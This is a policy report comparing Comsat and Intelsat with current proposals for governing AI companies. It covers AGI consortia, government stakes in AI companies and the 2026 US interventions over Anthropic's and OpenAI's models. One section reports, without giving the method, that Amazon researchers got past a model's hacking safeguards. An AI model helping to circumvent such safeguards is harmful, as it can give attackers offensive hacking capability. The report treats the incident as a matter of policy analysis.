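Comsat could not build a global network alone, because other countries had to build ground stations or let someone else do so. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries therefore founded Intelsat, an international consortium that owned the satellites. Comsat represented the United States and managed the system.

Each member's investment share set its share of the votes. The founders based the first shares on forecasts of telephone traffic, which favoured the United States, and included long domestic calls such as those to Hawaii. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), put the first American share at 60.1 percent, but Levin gives 61 percent. Levin's figure fits the rules better, because the agreement was meant to guarantee the United States a majority.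 New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. That would have cut 61 percent to 50.6 percent, but 60.1 percent to 49.9 percent.

The United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision with that majority alone. These needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European member. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent at the start, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

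The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and tied investment shares more closely to use. *A Review of International Telecommunications Industry Issues, Structure, and Regulatory Problems* (Cole, O'Rorke and colleagues, 1977) reports that Comsat's share had fallen to about 28 percent by 1977. Comsat was also losing its role as manager, which ended in 1979.

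Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite service for more than a decade. Then regional satellite systems developed in the 1980s, President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Because its rules banned price discrimination, when it cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to court poor countries by providing satellite service. Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new competitor in 1998, and its members privatised the rest in 2001.

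### Security

Comsat and Intelsat did what Washington wanted fairly quickly. Their first satellite, Early Bird, went into service in June 1965 with 240 telephone circuits, which raised transatlantic telephone capacity by more than half. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. The Soviet Union did not launch a rival system until 1971, and that system stayed small.

Private investors funded Comsat, as they had RCA. It raised $200 million from its first share issue and was to reimburse the government for launches. But the armed forces also built their own satellite systems, so the charter did not replace state operation, and neither had RCA.

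The charter did take longer to arrange. Congress passed the Act 15 months after President Kennedy announced the plan, and Early Bird's service began almost three years after that. RCA had opened within eight months, though with existing stations. Fifteen months is not long for a law, and it is much less than the eight years Congress took to limit foreign control of radio.

The United States gave up more control through Intelsat than it had through RCA. This was reasonable, because it needed other countries to join and had settled the issue it cared about most, the type of satellite, while it still had a majority. AT&T had planned medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. The government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because poorer countries and military units could use them with simpler stations. Intelsat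 built the kind the government wanted.

### Did the telephone companies run Comsat?

Critics of the Act expected AT&T to dominate Comsat. AT&T bought 29 percent of the stock, which was 58 percent of the carriers' half. Under the Act's voting rules, that would otherwise have been enough to elect four of the carriers' six directors, but the Act limited it to three. Levin describes two other ways AT&T might have gained control. It could have allied with another carrier or an equipment manufacturer on the board, or sent its calls through its own cables instead of Comsat's satellites. With fewer calls to spread the cost of the satellites over, Comsat would have had to charge more for each.

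The reply to the first worry is strong. Comsat's first board sold shares at $20, well below the legal maximum of $100, so that small investors could buy them, and about 130,000 did. It also cut AT&T's allotment when the carriers asked for too many shares. The carriers soon began to sell, and their holding dropped to about 38 percent after ITT, the second-largest carrier shareholder, sold 716,250 shares in 1968 (COMSAT, 1969). Both of ITT's representatives on the board resigned that year. By 1977 AT&T had sold its shares too. Comsat also started with a different kind of satellite from the one AT&T was developing, which it probably would not have done under AT&T's control.

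The worry about cables was more serious. The FCC let carriers charge enough to earn a return on the capital they had invested. If it allowed 10 percent, for example, a carrier that put $10 million into a cable could earn $1 million a year on it, but a carrier that leased the same capacity from Comsat had no investment to earn a return on. Carriers therefore had a reason to prefer cables even when satellites were cheaper.

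The FCC dealt with this by requiring carriers to fill cables and satellites in set proportions. When it approved a fifth transatlantic cable in 1968, it also made the carriers cut their telephone rates by 25 percent. The set proportions protected Comsat, but they meant a regulator decided how much of the traffic Comsat got.

The charter limited AT&T's power as a shareholder but did much less to limit its power as a customer. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph V. Charyk* (1986), Comsat's president denied that the company had deferred to AT&T when it entered the domestic satellite market, and said that the carriers' directors had stayed out of the detailed discussions. But he also said that AT&T was Comsat's biggest international customer and that "we had to tread carefully". Comsat ended up providing a domestic satellite system for AT&T, because AT&T had more than 90 percent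 of the traffic and Charyk saw no other way to pay for one.

### Competition

Comsat's charter was better than RCA's articles at keeping a monopoly in one market from spreading to another. When Comsat tried to expand into the domestic market, the FCC treated its international monopoly as a reason to restrict it. The FCC told Comsat that if it served AT&T, it could not run a second domestic system of its own. Comsat got around this only by taking a one-third stake in a venture with MCI and Lockheed, which had been among its strongest opponents. They had permission to build a system but no money, and once Comsat offered funding, they told the FCC that Comsat should have a role after all.

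The FCC also protected Comsat's competitors in ways that were harder to justify. It ruled in 1966 that Comsat should normally lease circuits only to carriers, which then resold them to the public. The next year it refused to let Comsat supply 30 circuits directly to the Defense Department, although the Act expressly allowed Comsat to contract with "authorized users, including the United States Government". These decisions meant Comsat had to sell through the companies whose cables competed with its satellites.

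Abroad, the government protected Intelsat from competition. A 1965 presidential directive banned launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. By the 1980s the drawbacks were clear. *The Great Satellite Shootout* criticized Intelsat for using low-power satellites that needed large ground stations, when high-power ones could have reached small dishes on customers' premises. Those ground stations and the local telephone connections accounted for 90 percent of the cost of a transatlantic call.

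### Accountability

The government could find out what Comsat was doing. The company, the President and the FCC each had to report to Congress every year, and the President appointed three of Comsat's directors. The other directors could outvote those three, just as RCA's directors could have outvoted Bullard if RCA had given him a vote. But unlike in RCA's case, officials who disagreed with Comsat also had legal powers to use against it.

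Comsat's stated duties were less helpful than they look. Keeping service cheap for most customers conflicted with serving poor countries early, because those countries had little traffic. Levin warned that Comsat could cite one of its many public goals to excuse conduct that hurt competition. Owen Young had similarly treated RCA's interest and the country's as the same, though Comsat at least had to cite a clause to justify its conduct.

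The regulator was not neutral either. Richard Colino, a lawyer at the FCC when it began to regulate Comsat, told the COMSAT History Project that the agency generally regretted that Comsat existed. It had wanted the carriers to own the satellite company among themselves. This may help explain the rulings of 1966 and 1967. A charter for RCA could have had the same problem if Congress had put Daniels, who wanted the Navy to own radio, in charge of enforcing it.

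Charters also go out of date. Congress changed the rules for electing Comsat's directors in 1969, after the carriers had begun to sell, but it kept the three presidential seats. Thirty years later, according to a U.S. Senate report, the ownership rules made it harder for Comsat to raise capital than for its competitors. Many of the Act's provisions lapsed in March 2000. Still, the government did have control over Comsat. The FCC was making binding rulings on the company, some of them poor, within four years of the Act, whereas RCA's critics had waited thirteen years for a consent decree.

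### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, think Intelsat could be a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They would copy Intelsat's weighted votes, which gave the United States primary control and its allies a say in important decisions. They would also start with a few allies and an interim agreement, since Intelsat took only two years to set up after the 1962 Act. They suggest such a project could steer AI towards safer uses, much as the government steered satellites away from AT&T's design.

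MacAskill and Hadshar concede four differences:

- AGI could bring far larger benefits than satellites did. They think this would make a deal easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot.
- It would also matter more to the military, so the United States might be less willing to share it. They suggest limiting full membership to close allies.
- Governments did much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled the rockets. Private companies lead in AI and own nearly all of the specialised chips.
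- The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, especially on chipmaking in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. This gives allies more to bargain with, though it could slow the talks.

The third difference seems the most damaging. Washington could protect Intelsat by refusing to launch a competitor's satellite, and it would need comparable power over AI companies. The interim agreement may not carry over well either. It worked because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. If the leader in AGI expected to pull further ahead, it would have little reason to make such an agreement or keep it. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a growing lead could make the United States less willing to agree. They do not claim that an international project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the European physics laboratory CERN or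 the Manhattan Project.

MacAskill later wrote a more detailed version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

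The second condition may matter more than the first. Votes follow investment, but companies could buy up to 23 percent of the equity and only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The United States would then need only the agreement of five other founders. MacAskill's stated figure of 52 percent suggests he does not intend this, but a treaty would have to rule it out.

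The plan also has physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Each founder's leadership would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the trained models. MacAskill only tentatively favours the idea, worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and does not currently plan to take the work further.

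His plan offers less protection against the companies that would do the work. The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If it hired only one, that firm could prove as hard to replace as AT&T was for Comsat.

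## What do today's proposals for AI champions and consortia contain?

In 1919 the Navy favoured one radio company but owned none of it. The American proposals now getting most attention would instead give the government part ownership of every leading AI company, without favouring any of them. Other proposals would put frontier AI development into a single project, run by either the United States or a group of countries.

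### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that AI companies might give the public a share, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay dividends to households. White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for over a year.

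A month later, trend.at's *OpenAI will US-Regierung Anteile übertragen* (2026), summarising a Financial Times story, reported that OpenAI had in mind a stake made up of 5 percent of its own shares and 5 percent from each rival, such as Anthropic. It was unclear whether the rivals would agree. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* noted in June that Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest in government shareholding.

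Under this plan the companies would stay in private hands and their managers would go on running them. Nobody has published terms for votes, board seats or public duties. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how it would use a stake. It also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to help pay for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

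Altman's stated reason is that Americans should get more of the gains from AI. OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would include people who own no shares. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, people without shares will lose out unless someone gives them shares or taxes shareholders.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, including friendship with Trump and government contracts. An economics paper, *Equity as Tribute*, turns this suspicion into a model in which companies give passive stakes to the government that regulates them. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if officials are friendly and $90 billion if they are hostile. Its owners would give away up to 10 percent to avoid the hostile policy. If they gave 5 percent, they would keep $95 billion, which is $5 billion less than if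 nobody had threatened them. Their consent therefore does not show that they gain from the deal. A government that can make a bigger threat can pay less for the shares.

As a supporter might point out, the public would gain financially regardless of how the owners feel. But the company would also expect something in return for its shares, most obviously softer regulation.

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company seems to have agreed to hand over shares. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still treated Altman's offer as a proposal on 5 November.

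### What Intel's shares allow the government to do

The government does own part of Intel, the American chipmaker, and the terms of that deal show how little control a stake can bring. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that $5.7 billion of this was grant money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme. The shares tied to the Secure Enclave money stay in escrow until Intel receives the payments.

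The department must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against everything else. Apart from cases where the law requires otherwise, it may vote freely on only three kinds of proposal:

- proposals that would break the share agreement;
- proposals that would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government;
- proposals that would seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the agreement.

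The stake also comes with no board seat and no right to information, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The Commerce Department can vote its shares, unlike Admiral Bullard, who had a seat at RCA's meetings but no vote. However, it has promised most of its votes to Intel's board, which it might want to overrule. If every share votes and a proposal needs a majority, opponents of the board must now win about 55.5 percent of the shares the government does not hold.

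The government has stronger influence through its warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. By July 2026 the government's original holding was worth $42 billion, or about $97 a share. At that price, it would gain roughly $18.5 billion from the warrants, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore give Intel a good reason to keep its factories without the government having to use any votes.

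The deal released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. Roytburg notes that it also removed profit-sharing and claw-back terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

Defenders of the deal cite the rise in the stake's value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, a gain taxpayers would not have received from a plain grant. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the stake something like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund. The LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, objects that the deal is "capital without control, ownership without governance". Both descriptions fit, because the stake has been a very good investment but would be a poor way to supervise an AI company.

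### The US Steel golden share

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions without ordinary ownership. The US government got one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The veto covers decisions such as closing plants, moving production abroad and moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

The administration used its golden share in US Steel within months of acquiring it. The company planned to pause production at its Granite City works in Illinois while continuing to pay the workers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the administration found this unacceptable and invoked the share. US Steel dropped the plan.

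The best argument for a golden share is that it gives the government a say in the decisions it cares about and leaves the rest to the owners, who can be foreign. In 1919 General Electric had to buy out British Marconi at a high price to satisfy Washington. A golden share might have let the British keep their money in the company. It would also have given the Navy a veto over foreign agreements, something RCA's articles did not do. In an AI company, a similar share could cover a sale to foreigners or the transfer of model weights abroad.

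But officials can use a national-security veto for other purposes. A pause at one steelworks, with the workers still on full pay, was more a political embarrassment than a threat to national security. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, see "overtones of a command economy" in the golden share, the Intel stake and similar deals, and consider some of them illegal.

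### Senator Sanders's half

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June to give the public both the money and the votes. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

The bill would impose a 50 percent tax, payable in stock. A company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. It would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stake would fall by half. The company would also owe further shares whenever it issued more, including to its employees, so the usual description of the tax as one-time is not quite accurate. If a company paid too little, the government's target stake would rise from 50 to 60 percent as a penalty.

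The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The last term covers developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies with other lines of business would have to split them off within 90 days. A taxed company could not share directors with a non-AI company or belong to one, so Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

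Seven commissioners would manage the shares, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president would choose them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. For five of the seats, the text requires the two leaders only to consult senior committee members from both parties. It requires no such consultation for the chair and vice-chair, though Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. A party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress could therefore shape the whole commission.

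The commission would have far more power than the Commerce Department has at Intel. It would hold half of each class of shares, including any with extra votes that founders use to keep control. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority. It could also usually pass what it wanted, because it would lose only if all the other shareholders voted against it, and shareholders seldom all vote or all agree. It would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency even when doing so cost the company money. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

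Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should share in the wealth and have a say in what happens next. He also wants Americans to be able to slow the technology down. A writer in The Nation (2026) considers money a fairly small part of the case for public stakes, partly because AI shares may be a bubble.

The payments are less certain than the publicity suggests. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that a yearly payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000, which would cost about $350 billion a year. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. If the fund relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, bringing the total to $700 billion a year.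 Congress would also have to vote for the payments, because the bill only authorises them. And if AI shares fell by 10 percent, the payment would fall from $1,000 to $900, which would give voters a reason to dislike any safety rule that hurt share prices.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that government stakes in an industry's dominant firms would reduce innovation and protect incumbents. A fund that owned half of every rival would gain little when one took customers from another. RCA's partners had a similar interest in one another's success once they all held RCA stock. The bill tries to protect competition by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate competing companies. But the same clause might stop the commission from telling two rivals to slow down together, which is one of the things Sanders wants it to do.

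### Forty companies and no exit

By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, in fields including chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, argues that these stakes are "bids for control, without an exit strategy", rather than rescues like past bailouts.

Klaassen's charge about control fits US Steel better than Intel, where the government promised to vote with the board. But the government also has influence beyond its formal rights, and may not need a vote to sway Intel. Intel warned investors that the government also had substantial powers over the laws and regulations that affect the company. The Cato Institute notes that Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive shortly before the company agreed to issue the shares.

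The point about exit is stronger, because the Intel agreement allows the government to sell its shares after the first year, through broadly syndicated offerings, but never requires it to. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts that the federal government held a minority stake in the First Bank of the United States. Congress set an end date for that bank by limiting its charter to 20 years.

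Government shares without an end date pass to whoever wins the next election. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals, looking ahead to 2028. A company that accepts the government as a passive shareholder under one president may therefore face more interference under the next. Intel's managers have a contract to protect them from this, but the Commerce Department may amend it unilaterally to comply with later federal law.

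It is also hard to tell what the government owns. In July, Roytburg counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, spread across at least four agencies with no shared record. Only one of those agencies, the Development Finance Corporation, had clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress had designed it for investments abroad. The present holdings have none of the oversight that came with the 2008 bank rescues, which included a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Even RCA's critics had a Federal Trade Commission report to draw on after four years.

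### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to go well beyond buying shares. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would start a government project to build artificial general intelligence. He mostly presented this as a prediction, though he also thought it necessary.

The companies could remain privately owned. Aschenbrenner thought they might work with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. They would join more or less voluntarily, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would provide money and protection from spies, and the project would answer to the national security establishment.

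He argued that a technology that could decide wars is too important to leave to start-ups, which cannot keep their secrets from a determined foreign state and have no proper chain of command for using such a weapon. He also argued that one project would be safer than a race. RCA offers some support for the argument about scale, since ocean traffic in 1919 probably could not have paid for two American companies.

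The main objection is that a single project would leave the government and everyone else without an alternative. When the Navy disliked RCA's conduct, it could encourage Westinghouse or Federal Telegraph, at least for a while. With only one AI project, there would be no competitor to encourage. Citizens would also have to worry that the officials meant to check the project would be its main customers.

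As of December 2026, several American companies are still competing at the frontier and there is little sign of a merger, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

### Soft nationalisation

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, replied to such forecasts in August 2024 with the report *Soft Nationalization*, which argued that a new Manhattan Project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The AI industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers, far more than a government could easily gather into one programme.

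The group expected the government to tighten its control gradually as national security concerns grew. Officials would combine policy tools as needed and take full ownership only as a last resort. The companies would keep their owners and managers, and their obligations to the government and benefits from it would depend on which tools officials had used. The group wanted people who work on AI safety to plan for a realistic version of government involvement, but it did not recommend this course.

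Events since then fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's. The government has bought shares in chipmakers and discussed taking shares in AI developers. It has used export controls and early access to models to influence what the developers release, but it has not taken over any of them.

The account fits so well partly because it is loose. Nearly any new rule or contract counts as another lever, so it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong. Soft nationalisation has a more serious weakness as a way to govern. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody has to approve them all together, and no single law lists what the companies must do. The Navy used a similar lever on General Electric in 1919, when Hooper threatened to lock up the New Brunswick alternator, and Congress had no part in it.

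### Consortia outside the United States and China

Most other countries have no leading AI company to buy into or take over. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that such countries pool money, computing power and researchers to develop advanced models together, since few if any could afford to do it alone.

The main argument for this is that a country relying on American models can lose them if the US government cuts off access. That risk became clear in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. American merchants had a similar worry about relying on British cables in 1917. The proposed alternative is an American-led coalition. eWeek reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued at the G7 for one that would cover AI rules, chips, access to models and safety. Allies might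 get what they need that way at far lower cost, but they would still be customers of American companies.

The "Airbus for AI" plan is named after the European aircraft maker, which French and German manufacturers founded in 1970 because neither could compete with Boeing alone. Spanish and British companies joined later. From 1979 the French and German partners held 37.9 percent each, the British 20 percent and the Spanish 4.2 percent. The partners' governments lent money to develop new aircraft, and Airbus repaid the loans from sales. An AI version would likewise use public money to support a company that sells a product.

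Airbus is an encouraging example because it caught up with Boeing, though this took about thirty years. Each partner was a supplier as well as an owner, so it had a reason to want more of the work even when another partner could do it more cheaply. Airbus became a single company only in 2001. RCA's fixed split of orders between its two manufacturers was a milder form of the same problem.

AI developers do not have thirty years, so a consortium would need to make decisions quickly. If every member has a veto, the consortium can move only as fast as its slowest member. Weighted voting, which Intelsat used, is faster but gives most control to whoever pays most. Small members may see little gain in swapping one dominant partner for another.

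The other difficulty is cost. Sanders's estimate that half the shares would be worth $7 trillion implies that investors value the companies covered by his bill at about $14 trillion. That figure includes chipmakers and data centres as well as AI developers, but it gives some idea of the capital a consortium would be competing with. Members might do better to aim for models somewhat behind the best. They would then have to explain why users should not download an open-weight model instead. The strongest answer is probably that members could trust how their own model was made and could not lose access to it.

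### The proposals beside RCA

The share proposals would give the government more ownership than it had in RCA, and except for Sanders's bill, they contain little about what the companies would have to do in return. Only the national project and the consortia would concentrate support on one organisation, as the Navy did with RCA.

| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Government rights | Number of firms | Privileges given | Duties owed |
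|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1919 | Private shareholders | RCA's managers | An officer at board meetings, if the directors agreed; no vote | One | Informal Navy support; no legal monopoly | 20 percent limit on foreign votes; American directors and officers |
| Intel stake, 2025 | Private shareholders; government 9.9 percent | Intel's managers | Votes that mostly follow the board; warrants | One of about 40 with government stakes | $8.9 billion, much of it from existing grants; lighter grant terms | Secure Enclave work; a penalty for giving up the foundry |
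| US Steel golden share, 2025 | Nippon Steel | The company's managers | Veto over certain decisions | One | Permission for the sale | Government consent for plant closures and similar moves |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | Private shareholders; government 5 percent | Each company's managers | Not settled | Several | None stated | The shares themselves |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Public fund 50 percent; other shareholders 50 percent | Each company's managers, under boards with public members | Half the votes; board seats | Every AI company above the threshold | None | New shares; separation from non-AI business |
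| Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2024 | Companies, perhaps in a joint venture with the government | A joint project | National security control | One | Public money and protection | Secrecy; work for national security |
| Soft nationalisation, 2024 | Private shareholders | Each company's managers | Whatever levers officials have used | All leading developers | Vary | Vary |
| Oxford and Airbus plans | Member countries, perhaps with companies | A joint organisation or company | Shared among the members | One for the group | Pooled money and computing power | Reliable access for members |

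## How does the US government already steer AI companies?

In 2026 the US government showed that it could delay or withdraw a frontier model without owning shares in the developer or choosing a champion. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. The government has not published the framework behind this system, so outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

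### The June executive order

The framework comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

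The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order ruled out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, views the order more favourably, because any workable mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the new test could provide one. But the test covers only hacking, and developers see the results only when officials think it appropriate.

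Officials had finished the framework by early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release it, and that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still withholding the details.

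### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much less voluntary method. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

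Commerce often sends private letters of this kind, for example to stop a chipmaker from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Commerce had told companies in three advisory opinions, still on its website, that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because Commerce has lifted the controls,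 a court may never decide whether it had.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official told the outlet that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

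Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more specific technical account. It reports that the Amazon method led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could reportedly produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials may have had evidence they could not release. But Anthropic named the models it tested, while the government published nothing that would let anyone check its account.

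On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for testing and research. It presented these commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, but it was negotiating for the return of its best product, so it is hard to tell how freely it made the commitments.

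### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, without needing a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

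A White House official nevertheless told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This may be narrowly true, because OpenAI could legally have ignored the request. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that had already released its model.

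In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner makes the full case that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. His think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but some on the right agree with him. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) contains the same argument, by a writer who predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice.

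Two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful. OpenAI also lacked the protections that the word "licensing" implies. Licence applicants usually know the conditions and can challenge a refusal, but OpenAI had no published conditions to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had pressured Anthropic earlier in the year over the terms of use in its contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

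In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still go too far.

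Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when the two men met on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

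Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

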